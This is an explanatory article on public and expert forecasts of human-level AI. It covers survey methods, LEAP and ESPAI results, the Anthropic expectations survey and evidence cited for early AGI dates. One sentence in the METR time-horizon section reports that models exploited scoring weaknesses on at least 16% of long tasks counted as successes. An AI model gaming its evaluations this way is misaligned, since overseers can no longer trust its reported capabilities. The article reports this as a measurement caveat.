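# How far current AI is from human-level intelligence: public and expert estimates

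## What is being estimated, and who is asked

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do the intellectual tasks people can do, such as following an argument, planning a project or learning a trade. Current systems do better than most people at some of these tasks and fall short at the rest. AI researchers, company staff, forecasters and the general public disagree about how large the gap is and how long it will take to close. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list that the research group AI Impacts last updated in January 2024, covers twenty surveys on when human-level AI will arrive, the earliest from 1972.

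To interpret any of these estimates, readers need to know which question the person was answering and what that person was in a position to know.

### Three meanings of "how far"

Asking how far AI is from human level can mean asking how much of human ability current systems already have. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the answer as a percentage. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means AI with broad human-level ability, which the paper defines as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten equally weighted domains, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. The domains are derived from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew from about a century of test results. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

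Newer models have since replaced both, but the two scores show why a percentage of human-level ability is a poor basis for predicting a date. The total rose thirty points in about two years, and a straight line through the two scores reaches 100% about three years after the second. But both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience and retain what one has learned. All thirty points came from other domains, so the line can't predict when memory storage will improve. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero in memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total.

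In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) give priority to the profile. They would test a system on ten faculties (a different ten, including attention and social cognition) and give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The result for each faculty is the percentage of those people whom the system outperforms. The profiles published so far are of hypothetical systems, because several faculties, including learning, lack good tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a doubt that applies to all measures of this kind, which is that nobody has settled whether a test item adapted from human psychology measures the same property in a machine. A person who can repeat a long string of digits backwards probably has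 a good working memory for other things too, but the same inference may fail for a computer program.

Most surveys ask instead how many years remain. Converting a share of the distance into a number of years requires a rate of progress and an assumption about whether that rate will hold. The economist Robin Hanson made the conversion explicit by asking AI experts what fraction of the way to human level their own subfield had come in the past twenty years. If an expert answers 10%, covering the whole distance takes 200 years at a constant pace, or under 70 if the pace doubles every two decades. AI Impacts sees a merit in Hanson's question, since experts know their field's past better than its future, but notes that turning what they have seen into a "fraction of the way" may be hard and may introduce errors.

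A forecast date also depends on which event is being forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three events. The first is when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, the second is when it is widely deployed, and the third is when its effects on society become measurable. Computer scientists usually forecast the first and economists the third. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

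The remaining meaning is whether present methods, which mainly train large neural networks on increasing amounts of data and computing power, can produce human-level AI at all. Someone who answers "no" may still expect human-level AI soon, if they think a new method is near, or may decline to name a year.

These answers can occur in any combination. An engineer might think that current systems have nine tenths of human ability, but that the last tenth, say learning on the job, requires a discovery nobody knows how to make. Her colleague might think the systems have less than half of human ability, but expect the industry's spending to supply the rest within six years. Even if they agreed on every test result published so far, she would call human-level AI close when asked about ability and far when asked about years, while he would say the opposite.

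### The terms

Burnell and colleagues recount that Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 paper and that Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. AGI has no agreed test, so each survey that uses the term has to supply one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a strict test, which requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

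The longest-running series of researcher surveys uses the term high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. The first paper in that series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a higher standard than matching one educated adult, since machines must outperform surgeons at surgery and translators at translation, and do both at lower cost. Other surveys use HLMI more loosely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), for instance, accepts "every or almost every task", and in some surveys the H stands for "human".

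Full automation of labour (FAOL), from the same survey series, concerns occupations instead of tasks. It arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. As defined, the two conditions are nearly the same, since an occupation is largely made up of tasks. Both questions include instructions to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work that depends on the worker being human, such as jury service.

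### The people who answer

The general public is the largest group, and it is difficult to sample. In a random sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of being selected. An opt-in sample consists of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually online and for money. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, used an opt-in sample for LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about once a month. They invited people who had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier studies, then recruited from underrepresented groups, such as Republicans over 50. They weighted the answers of about 1,400 respondents to match the US population in age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and party. Weighting cannot correct for traits outside that list, and people who enjoy long forecasting surveys may well differ from the rest of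 the public. Members of the public know how far AI has entered their own work and lives, but few follow the research.

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) goes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to about 20,000 authors from five conferences and one journal, and 2,778 replied, roughly 15% of those whose addresses worked. They kept the invitation vague about the subject to avoid drawing mainly people with strong views on it. The respondents know how AI systems work and where they fail. However, Grace and colleagues stress that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it, and they may know little about the non-technical forces that affect its course.

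The choice of conference also matters. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) discusses an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a meeting devoted to AGI, and notes that such people might lean towards early dates. AI Impacts gives two reasons why they might: optimists are more likely to join a project, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But people who work on AGI also have the most relevant expertise, so their estimates are still worth considering, with caution.

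Both reasons apply more strongly to laboratory staff. They see models before release and know what their employer plans to train next, which no outsider does. They also chose the job, and many have a financial interest in its success. They are hard to survey. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the experts on LEAP's original invitation list but only 8% of those who answered the first survey.

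Invited panels draw on several fields to avoid relying on any one group. LEAP's experts come from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research, and the organisers chose them as the sort of people policymakers would consult. An economist on such a panel may know a lot about how slowly firms adopt new machines but little about how a model is trained. Some groups are also more likely to respond than others. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members work on risks from advanced AI, were 14% of the invitees but 28% of the respondents. When Murphy and colleagues weighted them back down, the overall results hardly changed, which is some reassurance, at least about the traits they could observe.

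Superforecasters are qualified by their record of accurate forecasts. Most earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran on world events; the others did very well on a public forecasting site. They have practice in estimating probabilities, and anyone can check their record. But that record is mostly about geopolitics, and Sarma and colleagues caution that skill on short-term questions may not carry over to distant and unprecedented events. Superforecasters also have no special access to what the laboratories are building.

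In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. They first asked how likely AI capabilities were to progress slowly, moderately or rapidly, and then what would happen to the economy in each case. The answers show whether two people disagree about how fast AI will progress or about how that progress will affect growth and jobs.

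### How a timeline is stated and combined

A timeline is an estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive. It is better to give a probability for every date, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100, than a single year, which leaves out how sure the speaker is. The year at which the probability reaches 50% is that person's median.

Survey respondents estimate a few points instead of giving a probability for every year. In ESPAI, half of the respondents get fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate the number of years for each. The other half get fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimate the probability for each. The analysts then fit a smooth curve, rising from zero towards 100%, to each person's three points.

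The Forecasting Research Institute's recent AGI question has two stages. Panellists first give the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then assume that this happens and name the years by which it is 25%, 50% and 75% likely to have happened. To get the overall chance of arrival by a given year, a reader has to multiply the two answers. Someone who gives a 60% chance of arrival before 2100 and a conditional median of 2050 is putting only 30% on arrival by 2050, rather than the 50% that the median alone would suggest.

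Combining many people's answers requires further choices, such as whether to report the median or the mean. For example, five invented respondents might give median years of 2029, 2033, 2045, 2070 and 2150. The group median is the middle answer, 2045. The mean is about 2065, twenty years later, because the 2150 answer raises it. Neither figure shows the spread. Five people who answered 2043, 2044, 2045, 2046 and 2047 would have the same median, although their answers span only four years and the first group's span more than a century. If the respondent who answered 2150 had said "never" instead, the group median would still be 2045, but the mean would be undefined.

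Some respondents in these surveys answer "never". Grace and colleagues entered this as 100 million years, which would make an average of dates useless. They averaged probabilities instead. For each future year, they took the chance that each respondent's curve gave to arrival by then and computed the mean. A "never" answer therefore adds roughly zero to each year's average, however large the number entered for it. The combined median is the year in which this average curve crosses 50%. If the five invented respondents were each completely certain of their year, the curve would rise by 20 points at each of the five dates and cross 50% in 2045, the same as the middle answer. Real respondents are unsure, so the combined median can differ from the middle answer.

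Murphy and colleagues mostly report the median answer, citing research in which a simple median does well across many kinds of forecast. The usual reason for combining answers is that individual errors partly cancel out, which works best when people judge independently. Respondents who have all read the same few essays and news stories may share an error that no method of averaging will remove.

Very different forecasts can also produce the same combined probability. Two people who both give a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 average 50%, and so do two people who give 95% and 5%. The first two are both unsure, while the second two disagree, and one of them is badly wrong. To tell such cases apart, Murphy and colleagues merge the individual forecasts of a quantity into one pooled distribution and split its variance, a measure of spread, into the average variance within each person's forecast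 and the variance of the individual means. Surveying more people reduces neither part. It only measures the group's beliefs more precisely, so a survey's median date can have a narrow margin of error even when there is very wide uncertainty about the date itself.

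## What the public and experts answer to the same questions

Comparisons between the public and experts are most reliable when both groups have answered the same question, but few surveys allow that. In the surveys that come closest, Americans in 2018 expected human-level AI decades sooner than AI researchers did, but in 2025 and 2026 they expected slower progress than experts on most questions put to both groups. This apparent reversal could reflect changes in people's views or differences in what the surveys asked and whom they asked, and there is some evidence for both.

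### 2018: the public gives earlier dates

Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 for *High-level machine intelligence*. They told respondents that HLMI would exist once machines could do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". The median probabilities respondents gave for someone building it were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe also combined the individual answers into an average curve, as the organisers of ESPAI do, and this curve reached 50% in 2026. The same method gave 2061 for the researchers who took the first ESPAI survey in 2016.

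The two groups answered slightly different questions. The researchers' definition was stricter, requiring machines to outperform even surgeons at surgery, rather than just the median human. Most people have no medical training, so taken literally, a machine could operate better than the median human without being a good surgeon.

Zhang and Dafoe doubt that definitions explain the gap, because they think 35 years is too much to attribute to wording. They cite a July 2017 pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, in which they say the researchers' definition produced similar results. But the definition they print for the pilot concerns computers with the "intelligence of an average human being", which is again the looser standard. The pilot's median answers (44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067) therefore show that the public also gave early dates under a second loose definition,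 but not how it would have answered under the strict one.

Better evidence comes from other surveys. Toby Walsh surveyed both groups in a single study, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. As Zhang and Dafoe report the results, the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 and the median non-expert gave the same chance by 2039. This 22-year gap is smaller than the 35-year one, but experts again gave the later date. Walsh's non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, so they had already shown some interest in the subject and may not resemble the general public. In Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, experts put the 50% date between 2040 and 2050, well after 2026, even though the survey's definition was loose (most human professions, carried out at least as well as a typical human).

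The public in 2018 probably did expect human-level AI sooner than researchers did, but by less than 35 years. The 2026 estimate is weak evidence because Zhang and Dafoe asked about no date before 2028, so it depends on the shape of the curve they fitted between the present and 2028. People with no opinion may also pick a probability near 50%, and anyone who did that for 2028 was counted as expecting HLMI in about ten years. Half of the researchers were instead given fixed probabilities and named the number of years themselves.

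Among the 2,000 respondents in 2018, the 195 with a degree in computer science or engineering gave somewhat lower probabilities of HLMI than the rest. Their median was 50% by 2028, against 54% for the others, and 73% by 2068, against 88%. These graduates still expected HLMI much sooner than the researchers did.

### LEAP: the public expects slower progress

LEAP has made the most detailed comparisons since then. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the project, the panel's experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and the public sample answer alongside them. The institute plans to continue the surveys through 2028 and asks for forecasts that can be checked later.

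In the first three surveys, which began in June 2025, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of the comparable cases and more progress in 21%. In about 9%, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The table gives some of the larger differences.

| Forecast | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the best AI on FrontierMath by 2030 (median forecast) | 50% | 75% |
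| Share of respondents who expect AI to score at least 90% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 6% | 23% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 (median forecast) | 10% | 18% |
| US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles by the end of 2030 (median forecast) | 12% | 20% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 (median forecast) | 15% | 25% |

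FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. The FrontierMath forecast is the only one in the table that depends solely on what AI can do. The others also depend on how quickly companies, regulators and customers adopt AI.

The forecast of work hours has been misreported. Stanford HAI's widely read *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states in a highlight that experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of US work hours by 2030, against the public's 10%. The correct expert median is 18%, which Murphy and colleagues give in LEAP's own report and the AI Index gives later in the same chapter. Even the highest tenth of expert forecasts started only a little above 40%. The experts' median is therefore less than twice the public's, not eight times as high.

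A gap between medians can also overstate how much two groups disagree. Murphy and colleagues compared randomly chosen experts with randomly chosen members of the public and found that the expert was 16% more likely than chance to predict faster progress. If chance means an even split, the expert gives the faster forecast in about 58 of 100 pairs and the member of the public in the other 42.

The medians also have exceptions. Stanford HAI notes that the public predicted higher electricity use by AI than experts did, and gave a higher probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. The second exception seems inconsistent with the FrontierMath forecasts, since someone who expects AI to fail half of a set of hard problems should also doubt that it will solve a much harder one. The form of the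 questions may explain the inconsistency. Respondents estimated a score for FrontierMath, but for the prize problem they gave the probability of a single dramatic event, as the public had done for HLMI in 2018.

LEAP's early surveys also included a question about AI progress in general. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and predicted what share of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP* after critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, for example, does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can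 make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people, according to the description quoted in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a critique by the blogger titotal.

### LEAP in spring 2026

In the eighth LEAP survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, respondents estimated when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median answers of 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The question concerned AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, publishes time horizons for software tasks.

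The groups almost agreed about the near future. The horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The disagreement begins after that. Taken together, the public's two medians imply that the horizon would double in about eight months and then need roughly ten years to grow from three hours to eight. The experts' medians imply three or four years for a similar step, which is also a slowdown, but a much milder one. (These are medians of separate answers, so few individuals need hold exactly this pair of views.)

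On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already more than the public's median forecast for the end of the year. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts had.

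The institute also asked how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Respondents used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is a change on the scale of the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, while the public considered the higher levels less likely.

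Many of the respondents had also answered this question in the first survey, about nine months earlier. Their average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81 of a level. The levels measure impact, which depends on adoption as well as ability, and a respondent who expects AI to be disastrous could rate it as highly as one who expects it to cure every disease.

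The institute's published highlights give a median arrival year for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, both assuming it arrives before 2100. They give no median for the public, so LEAP's best evidence that the public expects slower progress in AI's abilities concerns software and mathematics rather than human-level AI directly.

### Americans and the staff of one AI company

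In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic asked US adults and its own employees mostly the same questions. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults between 11 and 23 August, and Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all departments between 9 and 12 August. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of that report, describes the method in detail.

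Both groups judged when AI could do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing an everyday email to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not any company would choose to use AI for the task. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could do already, but 91% of the employees expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. These percentages are the share of each group that expected this, not the probability that a typical member gave it.

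The 39% comes from adults in an opt-in online panel, so people who don't use the internet had no chance of taking part. Even after weighting, the sample may be more comfortable with technology and more familiar with AI than the country as a whole. Half of the adults answered about 2027 and half about 2030, so the 2030 results rest on half the sample, though that is still thousands of people.

Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", and Sacher and colleagues excluded these answers. If the share was 21% for the Nobel question, about 31% of all the adults asked said that AI would be capable of such a discovery by 2030. If all the undecided had said yes, the total would have been about 52%. How these answers are treated can therefore change the public's figure by many points, but not enough to reach 91%.

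Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose five points in a month to 44%, the largest change on any question. Random sampling would not usually produce a rise that large with groups of this size. Either opinion shifted or slightly different kinds of people answered, and in both cases the exact level is less certain than one would expect from so many respondents.

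The employees are a poor sample of AI experts. They all work for one company, many may not be researchers because the poll included all departments, and Anthropic did not weight their answers. Their 91% shows what people inside one leading laboratory expect and can't be read as the view of the field. As Park notes, the report repeatedly separates the employees' answers from the company's own plans and forecasts.

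The survey also asked about people's own jobs. On average, US workers thought AI could cover 28% of their working hours by 2030, while Anthropic's employees said 75%. More than half of the employees, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. These gaps are harder to interpret than the one about Nobel-level discoveries, where everyone was judging the same task. A nurse and a programmer could agree about the future of AI and still give very different answers, because AI is better suited to one job than the other.

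### How much of the reversal is real

Respondents to the 2018 surveys estimated when human-level AI in general would arrive, while respondents in the recent comparisons were asked about particular abilities and uses. The difference between their answers therefore doesn't show how far opinion has moved. The same person could consistently expect machines to beat the median human at nearly everything by 2035 and expect offices to adopt AI slowly before 2030.

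However, slow adoption can't fully explain the recent gap, because the public also gives lower or later answers than experts to questions about what AI will be able to do. This is true of the questions on FrontierMath, eight-hour software tasks and Nobel-level discoveries, but not of the Millennium Prize question.

The answer format may explain part of the reversal. In 2018 the public gave probabilities for fixed dates, which makes early dates look likely if people choose round numbers near the middle of the scale. For the eight-hour tasks, LEAP's respondents named a year instead. But the format does not explain the whole reversal, since the public also gave probabilities for the levels of the Technological Richter Scale and was more cautious there than the experts.

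The samples differ too. LEAP's public participants are unusually engaged, so carelessness is unlikely to explain their lower forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group systematically expected more progress. Anthropic's survey used a different panel and found a gap in the same direction, although its comparison group was company staff. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, whereas the 2016 survey went only to AI researchers. This probably matters little, because LEAP found hardly any difference between types of expert.

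Of these questions, only the one about AI's impact by 2040 was put to the same people in the same words more than once. Over nine months, the experts and superforecasters raised their estimates by more than the public did. That is a short period, and impact is not the same as ability, but if experts had been revising their views faster than the public for several years, they would have gone from expecting human-level AI later than the public to expecting it sooner. The experts' median of 2050 for AGI in LEAP is also earlier than the researchers' 2061 for HLMI, though the definitions and groups differ.

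It therefore seems likely that the two groups really have changed order, mostly because the experts' answers shifted. The size of the change is unknown, and measuring it would require asking both the public and AI researchers the 2018 question again in its original wording.

### Why the groups differ

Americans are more worried about AI than experts are, and one possible explanation for the public's estimates is that people who dislike AI prefer to think it is far off. In LEAP's spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. The gap is wider in a 2024 Pew Research Center survey cited by Stanford HAI, in which 73% of AI experts but 23% of US adults thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs.

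But the public was also more worried than the experts in 2018, when it gave the earlier dates. Zhang and Dafoe found that 34% of their respondents expected HLMI to be harmful on balance, including 12% who thought it could be extremely bad, possibly to the point of human extinction. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were more optimistic. On average, they gave a 27% probability to an extremely good outcome and 9% to an extremely bad one. The public was more fearful both when its dates were earlier than the experts' and when its forecasts were slower, so fear alone can't explain the difference in either period.

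How hopeful people are about AI also doesn't always match how soon they expect it to advance. In the Pew survey, 64% of US adults and 39% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, even though LEAP's public expects AI to assist with fewer working hours than the experts do. Zhang and Dafoe describe people who give early dates as "optimistic", which obscures this distinction, since their respondents on balance expected the result to be harmful.

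The evidence on media coverage is indirect. Pew found that the share of US adults who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. If hearing about AI mainly made people expect human-level machines soon, the public should have continued to expect them sooner than experts did, but on most measures it seems to have stopped doing so. Much of the coverage may concern AI's mistakes, its cost and the threat to jobs, which could worry readers without making human-level AI seem close. A national poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) in March 2026 found that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, which suggests that the coverage they had seen had not prepared them for the pace.

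Knowledge of the field is a more promising explanation, but it has to account for a reversal. In 2018 people with technical degrees were a little more cautious than other Americans, and researchers were far more cautious. By 2026 the experts were less cautious than the public. Knowing the field may have made people more cautious at first and less cautious later. Researchers in 2016 knew how badly AI systems handled ordinary language and common sense, which outsiders who had read about a computer winning at a board game might not have known. By 2026 researchers had watched successive models pass tests that were expected to remain too hard for years. This explanation fits the surveys, but none of them tests it directly.

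Sacher and colleagues explain the difference mainly by experience. Anthropic's employees build and use advanced models every day. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's employees said it cut a task to a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of US adults. Many other people use AI, but often only a little. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports a nationally representative survey in which American workers used generative AI across many occupations and tasks, but in most of these fewer than half of the workers used it at all.

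Experience may also explain why employees and the public agree about the consequences of AI once they agree about its abilities. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. The two groups seem to reason similarly about the labour market but start from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do.

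The explanation from daily use has two difficulties. First, if using better models were enough, the employees should also have had a much higher opinion of what AI can do today, but the two groups largely agreed about that. LEAP's medians for the end of 2026 were close as well. The disagreement is about how fast AI will improve from here, and a person learns little about that from one day's use of one model, however good. Somebody who has worked with a series of models, each better than the last, may though find it natural to assume that the next will improve by as much again. Second, the employees chose their employer, so some of them probably expected rapid progress before they joined.

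People closer to the technology do not always give faster forecasts. In LEAP's first three surveys, only 32 of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers showed a statistically significant difference. That is about 8%, not far above the 5% expected by chance. However, only 20 of the industry respondents worked at one of five leading AI companies, so the surveys could easily miss a difference specific to those companies. Superforecasters, who work outside these companies, provide stronger evidence. They expected slightly less progress than the experts on most questions, but gave the earliest date of the three groups for eight-hour software tasks, where METR had published measurements that anyone could extrapolate.

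## The case that human-level AI is here or a few years away

In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Several people who run or supply AI companies have given much earlier dates, and in September 2026 two of them said AGI had already arrived. Most of the case for early dates rests on measurements. AI systems have become more capable as companies used more computing power and better training, progress has sped up, and AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Supporters conclude that within a few years AI will gain the abilities it still lacks.

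### Who holds this view

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that day that Astra qualified as AGI, which OpenAI defines as systems that are generally smarter than humans, and added "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He also left readers to decide for themselves. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

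Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, followed within days with his own declaration that AGI had arrived. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported his statement on 8 September. Huang pointed to the pace of progress and to the hardware Nvidia sells, which OpenAI had used for Astra. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such declaration of the year. He had based the first on the popularity of AI agents. Neither he nor Brockman named a test that Astra had passed.

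Even people at OpenAI gave different answers. Three days after Brockman's briefing, the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported in *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* that an OpenAI executive estimated that the company was 80% of the way to AGI and expected it to have an internal AGI system by the end of 2026.

In January 2025, the heads of the leading AI laboratories mostly expected human-level AI in two to five years, or between 2027 and 2030, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The charity thinks the laboratory heads have been too optimistic in the past but also among the most accurate about recent progress, and it suspects they are wrong by only a few years. Most of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, so many of them would presumably agree with the laboratory heads.

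Some outside forecasters expect AGI only slightly later. In February 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave, on average, a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates had moved two years later over the previous year, but the forecasts predate Astra and the other advances of late 2026.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says in an interview for Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived years ago, with the first large language models. These models are trained only to predict the next word, but doing that well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, and people can then ask the model for almost anything. On this view, the early models were already general, just not very good. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, objects that a truly intelligent system would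 learn much more from far less reading. Both could be right, since a system may be able to attempt any task and still do many of them badly.

### Abilities have risen with computing power and better training

OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, Revell reports, with another 400,000 to come. Companies have also learned to get more from each chip. To measure this, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the publicly known training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over those years, better data cut the computing power needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their experiments used a tiny fraction of the computing power that goes into a leading model, so the figures may differ at full scale.

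METR's time horizons show how far these inputs have raised performance. A time horizon is the length of the tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate. LEAP asked about an 80% success rate, but METR's best-known figures use 50%. At 50%, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a page that tracks METR's data. The horizon of the best models has doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days).

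A supporter can use these numbers to estimate a date. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, between seven and eight doublings from 12 hours. If each doubling takes 129 days, AI would complete year-long software projects with a 50% success rate about 2.6 years after Opus 4.6, in the second half of 2028. The confidence interval gives a range of two to a little over three years after Opus 4.6.

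The calculation extends far beyond anything METR has measured. In January 2026, METR (2026) doubled the number of its tasks that take eight hours or longer, but only to 31 out of 228. Reviewers of the runs scored as successes on such long tasks judged at least 16% illegitimate because the model had exploited a weakness in the scoring. By October, several newer models had no published horizon.

Supporters can reply that such errors change the date very little. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were six hours instead of 12, AI would reach year-long projects one doubling, or about four months, later. Only a slower rate of doubling would change the date by much. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Some abilities still improved exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's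 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is meant to test how well a system copes with an unfamiliar environment. The system gets no instructions and has to work out, by acting, how the environment behaves and what the goal is. At the benchmark's launch in March 2026, the foundation reported that people could solve every environment and that the leading models scored under 1%. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. In November, Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 79%, according to two posts that month by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

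Those scores come from a standard setup used for every company's models. Astra's September score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with an adapter that let the model keep its reasoning from one request to the next. The software around a model can matter as much as the model, which makes any single score hard to interpret. Supporters might say the adapted score is fairer, since a person also remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. Companies may also have trained their models on similar puzzles, and ARC Prize warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. Still, AI went from almost completely failing a test that people could pass to a near-perfect score in about six months.

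AI has also helped do something that no person had done, which a test score can't show. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, recounts that he found it with Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. LEAP had asked its respondents about the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis.

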